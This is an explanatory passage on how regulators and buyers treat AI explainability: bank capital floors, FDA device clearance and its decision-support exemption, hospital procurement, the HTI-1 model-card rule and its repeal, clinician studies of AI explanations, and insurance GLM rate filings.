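Some supervisors' advisers think the rules should be more flexible. The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, published *Managing explanations* by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues in 2025. The paper found that rules on model risk seldom mention explainability but imply it by requiring documentation, validation and independent review. These requirements would be hard to meet with complex AI models, and the available explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable.

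The paper proposes that supervisors recognize a trade-off between explainability and performance, and let a bank use a model it can't fully explain if the model performs better and the bank assesses and controls the risks. A fraud detector that catches more fraud might qualify if employees review the payments it blocks. The argument is strongest where mistakes show up quickly and the bank can reverse them. It is weaker for a mortgage model, whose better performance may reflect a few good years.

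Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest stricter limits when a bank uses AI to calculate its required capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain risks, or set an output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. Suppose a standard formula requires $100 million and a bank's model calculates $60 million. A 70% floor would require the bank to hold $70 million, however good the model is.

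A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. It could also give explanations a price. If a supervisor lifted the floor for a model that the bank could explain well, the bank in this example would need $10 million less capital. If capital costs the bank 8% a year more than borrowing, a convincing explanation would be worth up to $800,000 a year. The paper does not propose this exchange, and a supervisor who offered it would need a way to tell a faithful explanation from one that only sounds convincing.

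## How medical software is cleared and how hospitals buy it

Hospitals often buy AI from vendors, so they have even less chance than a bank's validators to study how a model works. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many of these products before vendors can sell them. A hospital can learn something from that review about how well the software performs, but much less about how it reaches its answers.

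### Clearance depends on performance

Suppose a start-up makes software that marks possible tumors on chest CT scans. Because the software analyzes medical images, it is a medical device under US law. The start-up will probably use the 510(k) pathway, which requires it to show that the software is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 668 of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2023 had used this pathway.

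The start-up has to state an intended use, such as helping radiologists find nodules in adults, and supply labeling for the software's users. It also has to support its claim of equivalence, typically with test results, such as how many tumors the software found in 300 old scans and how often it marked healthy tissue.

The start-up generally doesn't have to explain why the software marked a particular spot. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, regulators judge reliability mainly from performance tests and development documents, without understanding the model's internal logic. Lin and colleagues note that about a third of the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway descend from devices that contained no AI. This is possible because two devices can be equivalent even if they reach their answers differently.

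*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the argument for this approach the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less anyone needs an explanation. This argument depends on the quality of the tests. The pneumonia network could have passed a test at the hospitals whose data it was trained on, so a seller needs to test its software on patients from other hospitals.

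### Explanation as a way to avoid clearance

Software that doesn't read images can sometimes escape device regulation altogether, and here an explanation can save the seller money. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision-support software for health professionals. As the FDA (2026) summarizes the conditions, the software must:

1. not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace;
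2. display, analyze or print medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so avoid relying primarily on them.

The CT software fails the first condition, so no explanation could exempt it. The same is probably true of most AI devices on the US market, since radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025 (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*).

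A competitor could avoid the problem by having the radiologist read the scan. Its software would then draft a summary of the radiologist's findings, with a recommended diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such a product if it meets the other conditions and the radiologist reviews and finalizes the draft. If the software also measured the nodule on the image, the rules would apply.

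The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing their method, data and validation results in plain language, including any patient groups for whom the software's performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. For example, a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease might list the blood pressure and smoking history it used and warn that a blood test was missing. The FDA expects this even of complex or proprietary software, but developers may use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for a recommendation.

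Much of this is documentation, which a developer can write without tracing what the model computed for a given patient. But the FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also suggests that some developers test whether users can work with the information, though such a test doesn't check whether the explanation accurately describes what the model computed.

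Tools for urgent decisions also fall outside the exemption. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, even if it uses the same inputs as a long-term risk tool that the FDA would not regulate.

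The FDA issued two versions of this guidance in January 2026. The first replaced a 2022 version on January 6, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and the second replaced the first on January 29. The most important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions for exemption. Such software still falls outside the exemption itself. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says the January 6 changes allow more products onto the market without FDA review. Tools for urgent decisions gained less, and an analysis in the National Law Review warns that they still run a higher risk of counting as devices.

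The change makes explanations more valuable to sellers, because a product that gives a single answer can now avoid clearance if clinicians can review the basis for that answer. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labeling and interfaces that support clinicians' own judgment. But a barely adequate explanation saves a seller as much as an excellent one. A hospital that buys an exempt product also gives up any FDA review of its performance.

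### What sellers disclose

A hospital that is considering the CT software can read the summary the FDA publishes for each cleared device. Lin and colleagues went through these summaries for all 691 devices and recorded what each one contained:

| Information | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of real cases the software found) | 24.0% |
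| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Performance by sex, age, race or another characteristic | 8.7% |
| Demographics of the people in the study | 4.5% |

Disclosure has improved in some ways. Of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 19.3% had published results for separate groups of patients, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But the share with published results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. The FDA sees more evidence than it publishes, so a company may have run a test that isn't in the summary, but a hospital would have to ask the seller to find out.

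Sellers' documents have gaps too. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products on intended use, development, ethics, validation and warnings about deployment. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Every seller specified the software's inputs and outputs, but only seven summarized the method, five disclosed where the training data came from and three described how people had labeled it. A hospital could therefore know what the software needs and produces but not whether it was trained on patients like its own.

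Evidence that the products help patients is even scarcer. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

### From committee to contract

In the joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five professional societies say hospitals should decide what they want to improve, and how they will measure it, before they choose a product. A hospital might want the CT software to reduce missed tumors or to clear a backlog of scans, but only the first goal gives it much reason to ask how the software recognizes a tumor.

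A committee usually chooses the software. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes one at a large UK teaching hospital that includes radiologists, other clinicians, managers, and IT and governance staff. In the United States, 74% of hospitals have several teams that evaluate predictive AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026). Medical practices are less organized. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 56% of 328 practice leaders polled in January 2026 had no formal AI policies or oversight. In the *2023 Industry Perceptions Survey on AI Adoption and Return on Investment*, AI vendors said that radiologists were not the buyers in hospitals, so the people who would see an explanation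 often don't control the budget.

The committee then sends vendors a questionnaire or invites bids. When hospital networks in England bought chest-imaging AI under a national program, each network received four to nine bids, and panels scored them on criteria such as clinical effectiveness, cost, and environmental and social impact. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports that several panel members said the documents didn't help them make an informed choice. Vendors had sent so much material, some of it too technical, that the panels could easily miss key details.

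A local test is a more direct way to find out whether the software works. Suppose a hospital runs the CT software on old scans from 50 patients with confirmed tumors, and the software finds 45 of the tumors. The detection rate in the test is 90%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. If all five missed tumors lay against the chest wall, the hospital would also have found a possible weakness in the software without any explanation from the vendor.

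Many hospitals don't run such tests. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites several surveys. In one, 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed its accuracy and 56.9% assessed bias. The American Hospital Association points out that some rural and other small hospitals lack the staff for ongoing checks.

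Hospitals that don't test a tool themselves have to trust its vendor. In August 2022, the California Attorney General began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities when using commercial decision tools. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and reported that vendors often kept important information behind "proprietary walls". Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias. The department reported these findings in a letter opposing a federal plan to drop a model-card requirement, and didn't give the number of hospitals. The letter is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

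The contract has to deal with liability. The American Hospital Association argues that uncertainty about who is responsible for a harmful recommendation is a significant barrier to adoption, and that vendors' secrecy about their algorithms makes flaws harder for hospitals to find. An explanation might help a doctor justify following the software. But a hospital could also ask the vendor to cover part of any damages, which would limit its losses even if nobody could explain the mistake.

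Reimbursement gives hospitals little reason to pay more for explanations. The association says US payment for AI is narrowly defined and doesn't cover all the costs, and it wants payment to include the time clinicians spend checking AI outputs. Abulibdeh and colleagues complain that payers cover FDA-cleared devices without evidence that patients do better. Neither describes a payment that depends on explainability. If a hospital receives the same fee for using the CT software with or without an explanation, any extra cost of the explanation comes out of the hospital's budget.

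### Where explainability ranks

One radiotherapy clinic has published the weights it would give each criterion. In *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, its staff rescored six products that outline organs and tumors on scans, using a scale from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Data security and responsibility | 20% |
| Billing structure | 20% |
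| Performance | 20% |
| Integration with existing systems | 15% |
| Input data and uses | 15% |
| Vendor support | 5% |
| Transparency and ethics | 5% |

Raising a vendor's transparency score from the minimum to the maximum would add 0.2 points to its overall score, the same as raising its billing score by one point. The vendor with the best transparency score, 3 out of 5, did poorly on integration and data security. The low weight may be reasonable for this kind of software, since a clinician can check and correct the outline. It would be harder to defend for a tool that only produces a risk score. The clinic lists transparency together with ethics, so explanations account for at most part of the 5%.

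Choice experiments cover more people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between imaginary AI tools. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses the studies covered. Seven of the studies included clinicians or other medical staff:

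| Participants | Explainability included | Price included | Most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 US primary care providers | Yes | No | Effectiveness |
| 66 US radiologists | Yes | No | Effectiveness |
| 82 Australian radiation oncology staff | Yes | No | Effectiveness |
| 114 German radiologists | No | Yes | Time savings |
| 109 Dutch trauma surgeons | No | Yes | Presentation of information |
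| 39 medical staff and 318 residents in China | No | Yes | Interaction with the AI |
| 362 clinicians in Ghana | No | No | Interaction with the AI |

The first two rows come from *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Hendrix, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) and *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022). In all three experiments that included explainability, clinicians cared most about effectiveness, but explainability was never the least important feature. None of the seven experiments included both explainability and a price, so they can't show what clinicians would pay for an explanation.

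The German experiment does show which features an explanation would have to compete with. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) asked radiologists to choose between tools that cost €3, €6 or €9 per scan. On average, a tool that made diagnosis 50% faster was worth €5.16 more per scan than one that made it 10% faster. A tool that found abnormalities the radiologist would miss was worth only €3.02 more than one that didn't. Most of the participants worked in German outpatient practices, which earn more by handling more patients but little more by improving quality.

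If reading an explanation reduced the time saved by five percentage points, these radiologists would have to value the explanation at about €0.65 per scan to make up for the delay. The researchers interviewed five radiologists to help draw up a list of seven features to consider for the experiment, and explainability wasn't among them. Participants responsible for a budget were more sensitive to price than the others, so actual buyers may be harder to persuade than the average radiologist.

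Interviews give a similar impression. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians who discussed software for reading heart traces did not necessarily want to know how it reached a decision, as long as someone could guarantee high accuracy. One, who described clinicians as overwhelmed, said "I actually want to know less". But a few thought explanations would increase trust and reveal an algorithm's weaknesses.

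Ten UK nuclear medicine radiologists were more enthusiastic about explanations in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*. They used a simulated AI to judge how far lung cancers had spread, and were more willing to adopt it with any of the three kinds of explanation than with none. But they didn't have to pay for the explanations or give up accuracy or speed to get them. The clinicians in the other study were imagining software with guaranteed accuracy, which no vendor can offer. Both groups could be right about their own situation, because an explanation is worth more when a doctor has reason to doubt the answer.

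Members of the public may care more about explainability than clinicians do, though patients rarely choose a hospital's software. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a choice experiment with 596 people in Singapore, explainability accounted for 27.7% of the total importance of all features, second only to who was responsible for decisions.

### Weak demand or weak bargaining power

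The clinic's scorecard and the choice experiments suggest that hospitals want speed and accuracy and don't value explanations much. Buyers also have plenty of choice, at least in radiology. A radiologist at a Swedish hospital, interviewed for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, said there were hundreds of products on the market. If many hospitals insisted on explanations, some vendors would probably compete to provide them.

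The California inquiry supports a different reading, that hospitals want more information but can't make vendors provide it. A vendor may refuse to reveal its training data to one hospital if it expects a hundred others to buy without asking. Each hospital would benefit if another forced the disclosure, so none has much reason to refuse to buy until the vendor discloses. It then makes sense for hospitals to ask the government to require disclosure, and the associations for hospitals and medical practices have both called for transparency standards. The California Department of Justice also cites a survey of more than 150 members of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% rated transparency as important, though they didn't have to give anything up to say so.

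English hospitals had more bargaining power than most, because vendors had to qualify for a national program before they could bid. The hospitals received plenty of documents but still struggled to use them. So greater bargaining power probably won't be enough unless hospitals have staff who can interpret what vendors send, or a rule makes vendors send less and write it more clearly.

The two readings are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The hospitals in California lacked information about how vendors built their models and whether the tools were biased, which documentation and validation evidence could supply. Few of the complaints are about missing explanations for individual outputs. Healthcare Innovation reports one exception, from the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, which objects that doctors have to document and defend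 their reasoning and can't do so properly if they act on software whose logic they can't see.

The start-up with the CT software would probably win more contracts by testing the software on each hospital's own scans than by explaining every mark it makes. The test would give the hospital evidence about its own patients, and its committee could understand the result without knowing anything about neural networks.

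## Whether clinicians use the explanations they are given

The hospitals in the California inquiry wanted vendors to tell them more about the tools they sell. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required some vendors to do so, but the government is now repealing the rule, partly because it found no evidence that anyone read the disclosures. Researchers have also shown explanations to clinicians and measured the effect on their decisions.

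### A label for each predictive tool

Software for patient records often includes tools that predict things like which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for this software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that certified products support the care provided by 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of US hospitals.

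ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supplied and to manage the tools' risks. The attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its test performance and the developer's plan for maintaining it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Together they make up a model card.

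Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool from a separate company had no right to a card under the rule. Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access only to a limited set of identified users.

HTI-1 required documentation and some validation evidence, but no explanations of individual outputs. ONC expected hospitals to use this information to choose more accurate tools, which would catch more illness early. It estimated that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. The estimate depended on hospital staff reading the information and choosing different tools because of it.

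### ONC's case against its own rule

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove the duty. The agency wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or modified an attribute, or that the cards had led anyone to remove an untested algorithm or test one on local data (Federal Register, 2025). It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable.

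ONC also cited developers' complaints that the requirements were a burden and held back innovation. Developers of certified software objected that technology companies selling similar AI outside the program didn't have to meet them, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. It also cited the president's order that agencies review rules that might weaken America's lead in AI.

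ONC's source for the claim that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards is a letter from the EHR Association, the trade group for companies that make electronic health records. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those companies pay to produce the cards and sent the letter in April 2025, less than four months after the duty began. They could still be right, since they often hear from hospitals, but ONC cited no data from them on how often users opened a card.

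ONC released the final rule repealing the model-card duty on October 26, 2026, and the duty ends on December 28. The EHR Association (2026) said that day that it was pleased ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the savings ONC expects from the whole rule. That total covers the removal of 14 certification criteria and changes to seven others, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

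ONC did give way on other parts of its proposal. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that ONC had planned to remove 34 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, but kept those 13 after most commenters objected. Healthcare providers had warned that developers might drop security features, and small and rural providers worried that they lacked the bargaining power to get those features back through contracts. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters also opposed removing the model cards, but ONC removed them.

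Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, while the market can decide how a vendor should explain its AI. This is hard to reconcile with what hospitals told California. A hospital can't find out whose records a vendor used for training unless the vendor tells it, and a rural hospital without the bargaining power to demand a security feature probably can't demand that information either.

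ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Nonalgorithmic objects that many tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. This slightly overstates the gap. Vendors that rely on the exemption from device regulation must let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation, so these vendors have a reason to write part of the card.

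### Few clicks could still matter

ONC's failure to find published research is weak evidence about whether clinicians use the cards, because the agency issued its proposal just under a year after the duty began. A researcher would have needed most of that year to collect data and more time to publish the results.

Usage figures would have been more informative, and developers can produce them. In the part of the same proposal that would drop a requirement for software that reconciles medication lists, ONC cited Epic's report that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications. ONC gave no comparable figure for model cards.

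A low figure could also be misleading. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who govern, buy and check the safety of software. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinicians who never open the cards, and a committee of five who each read the cards for 20 tools once a year. That is only 100 openings a year. But if one card shows that a developer never tested its tool on children, and the committee keeps the tool out of the children's ward, those few readings affect every child the hospital admits.

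This reply doesn't fully answer ONC, which counted administrators as well as doctors and nurses and also looked for signs that hospitals had changed which tools they used. The best answer would be an example of a hospital rejecting or restricting a tool because of its card, but no such case seems to be public. In its letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice wrote that providers had told it clear and comprehensive information from vendors was important. It argued that if some of them found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards instead of abandoning them.

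California also pointed out that a card's usefulness depends on its accuracy, and cited a settlement between the Texas Attorney General and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products. Even if a card's claims are false, a hospital can hold the vendor to them later more easily than if a salesperson had made them in a meeting.

### What hospitals say they want and what they adopt

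About 90% of respondents to the Coalition for Health AI's March 2025 survey rated transparency as important. Support was particularly strong for publicly disclosing models' limitations and testing for bias. The respondents included academics, professional services firms and technology companies as well as health systems, so the 90% doesn't describe hospitals alone.

The coalition's voluntary model card is better evidence because health systems had to do something to adopt it, which presumably took staff time. The California Department of Justice reports that 36 of them did, including Kaiser Permanente, UMass Memorial and the University of Texas system. But HTI-1 was already making many vendors collect similar information, so adopting the card may have taken little extra work. The number of adopters also doesn't show whether anyone read the cards or chose a different tool because of them.

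The repeal will provide a better test of demand. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A hospital that rejects a cheaper vendor for refusing that clause shows some willingness to pay. Cards that stay online after December 28 would be much weaker evidence, because vendors have already built them and can keep them at little cost. Contracts signed by large health systems will be the most informative, since a small hospital may want a card but be unable to get one.

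### Explanations of individual patients

Doctors need a different kind of help to decide whether to believe a tool about a particular patient. Supporters of case-level explanations hope these explanations will reveal when a model has learned the wrong thing, as the pneumonia network did. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

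The experiment involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. In some cases they saw predictions from a standard AI model. In others the model had a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation with the predictions, which was a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had most influenced the model.

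Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| Prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that gain could have been due to chance. If the estimates are right, AI without explanations would do more harm than good once about 20% of its predictions were biased in this way, and explanations would raise that threshold to about 33%. That would be useful, but clinicians would still follow a lot of bad advice.

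The bias may have been unusually hard to spot in this setting, because each clinician saw only a handful of cases. A radiologist who noticed the same odd highlight on 50 X-rays might start to suspect the model. On the other hand, doctors on a busy ward would have less time than the participants did to study a highlighted image.

Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right, as happened with the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The AI either highlighted part of the image or showed a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was right, physicians who saw highlights diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly, compared with 85.3% for those who saw earlier cases. When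 it was wrong, both groups did poorly, at 23.6% and 26.1%. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients, with and without a model's recommendations. The recommendations did not significantly improve their choices overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did on their own.

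Clinicians may like explanations even when the explanations don't improve their decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), compared an ordinary AI with one that explained its predictions in words and marked the relevant parts of the skin lesion. The explanations increased clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system, but did not make clinicians significantly more accurate than they were with the AI's predictions alone. A vendor could accurately report that doctors prefer its explained product, and a hospital could mistake that for evidence of better diagnoses.

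Averages can also hide large differences between users. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. Ten people are too few to show much about who benefits, but a hospital that buys one explanation screen for its whole staff will probably get mixed results.

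*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The experiments used many kinds of explanation, so a good one could still help in a particular job.

### Where doctors look

Most of these studies infer from the final decision whether a clinician used the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) measured attention directly by tracking the eyes of 19 intensive care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite. The physicians decided on prescriptions first on their own and then with an AI recommendation and an explanation on the screen. Some of the recommendations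 were unsafe.

The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. But they did not look noticeably longer at any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. Explanations should have been most useful in these cases, yet the physicians seem to have relied on their own knowledge of what dose is reasonable.

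The physicians who rated explanations as more useful did not spend more time looking at them. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), the AI's recommendation strongly influenced the doses that 86 intensive care doctors chose. Adding a simple explanation had no further effect, and the doctors' ratings of its usefulness did not predict whether it influenced them.

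This is a problem for survey estimates of demand, including the coalition's 90%. It also differs from Chan's finding among participants acting as loan officers, many of whom seem to have avoided explanations so as not to learn an unwelcome fact. The physicians had no obvious motive to avoid explanations and could see them at no cost, but still didn't turn to them for help.

### Validation instead of explanation

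Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on case-level explanations before most of these results appeared. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they warn that a highlighted image shows which area influenced a model's output, but not which feature of that area mattered. If the highlight covers part of a lung, the output may be based on signs of pneumonia or on some irrelevant texture in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that it was based on what they would have looked for, so the explanation can reassure them without good reason.

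They also argue that a post-hoc explanation is an approximation with its own errors, so a doctor who doubts the prediction must also decide whether to trust the explanation. Doctors often use treatments without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed acetaminophen for decades while scientists only partly understood how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it was safe and effective. The three researchers therefore recommend thorough validation in many groups of patients. They would keep explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases.

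In Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Anyone can see from this, without knowing how the AI worked, that it was a poor guide to which requests to refuse. Developers still need to find out what it got wrong in order to repair it, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept the use of explanations for that purpose.

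Their argument supports keeping model cards, because much of a card is validation evidence. It shows which patients the developer tested the tool on and how well the tool performed. HTI-5 also removes developers' duty to manage their tools' risks. Unless contracts require more of developers, hospitals will have to do more of the validation themselves, and many didn't check the accuracy of their AI even while the rule was in force.

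The comparison with drugs is limited because a pill is chemically the same in every hospital, while an AI model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. A validation study of a model may be out of date within a year or two, much sooner than a drug trial, which can support decades of prescriptions. This is mainly a reason to validate models more often, and it doesn't show that explanations would be a better check on a model's accuracy.

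A stronger objection is that validation measures a model's performance across a group, while a doctor has to treat one patient and may have information the model lacks. Suppose a sepsis tool flags a patient just after a nurse has given them an asthma drug that speeds up the heart. If the heart rate triggered the alarm, the doctor could reasonably wait and check again, but a high white blood cell count would be more worrying. The doctor can't find out which one triggered the alarm from a validation study, but could from a faithful list of the inputs behind it.

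The trials don't refute this objection, because most of them asked clinicians to assess patients they had never met from a written description or an image. The clinicians therefore had little knowledge of their own to combine with an explanation. But the objection only supports explanations that name facts a doctor can check, such as a heart rate, and offers little support for a colored patch on an X-ray.

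Hospitals may not need to pay for a separate explanation product. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and recommends inherently interpretable models. She argues that these often perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are well-defined measurements, as they are in most patient records. For example, a hospital that scores sepsis risk with a points table can see from the table that a patient's heart rate added three points and the blood count added none.

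## How insurers' pricing models are approved

Readable models of the kind Rudin recommends are already standard in US car and home insurance. Most insurers in these markets calculate prices from tables of factors. State officials review the tables, often before insurers can charge the resulting prices.

### What an insurer files

State laws generally prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate (too low to cover claims) or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that wants to change its prices sends each state's insurance department the proposed rates and the rules for applying them, usually through an online system called SERFF. Some states have to approve the rates first, while others let the insurer start charging them and can object later.

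If the rates come from a predictive model, the department may also want evidence about the model. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* advises them on what to request but doesn't change the legal standards. It sorts the information into levels. Reviewers need the first level to begin, and it covers the type of model, its data and variables, its assumptions and how well it fits the data (NAIC, 2023). The most detailed level covers the model's basic building blocks. The NAIC says reviewers typically request it only if they have serious concerns that the rates may be unlawful.

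The department sends its questions to the insurer as "objections". A reviewer might ask why the surcharge for one district is larger than the claims data support, or how the model performed on customer records that the developers had not used to build it. The insurer's answers can lead to another round of questions, and each round delays the new prices.

Many state departments have few or no actuaries, so they can ask the NAIC's staff for a free technical report on a model. The NAIC (2025) describes this service in a draft manual. The staff don't recommend approval or rejection, and they don't test for disparate impact. They planned to review mostly models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors operating in at least ten states, and to accept no more than two new models a month from any one state. The draft's checklist of required documents covered only generalized linear models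 (GLMs), with checklists for other types to follow. An insurer with a less familiar model could therefore expect more questions and a longer wait.

### 600 times three factors

A GLM predicts an outcome, such as the cost of a driver's claims, from a weighted sum of the driver's characteristics. Insurers usually apply the weights to the logarithm of the cost:

ln(μ) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

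Here μ is the expected cost, each *x* is 1 if the driver has a characteristic and 0 otherwise, and each β is a weight that the software estimates from past claims. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the expected cost is a base rate times one factor for each characteristic. A weight of 0.223, for example, becomes a factor of 1.25.

Suppose an insurer's base rate is $600 a year:

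| Characteristic | Factor | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | $600.00 |
| Aged 21 to 24 | 1.25 | $750.00 |
| No claims in five years | 0.90 | $675.00 |
| Parks on the street | 1.10 | $742.50 |

The price is 600 × 1.25 × 0.90 × 1.10 = $742.50. A reviewer can check each factor against the insurer's claims data without rerunning the model. Suppose the data put the age factor (1.25 here) between 1.15 and 1.29 with 95% confidence, and the parking factor (1.10) between 0.94 and 1.29. A factor of 1 means no effect. The whole range for age is above 1, so the evidence supports charging young drivers more. But the range for parking includes 1, so the reviewer can ask the insurer to justify that surcharge or drop it. Dropping it would cut this driver's price to $675.

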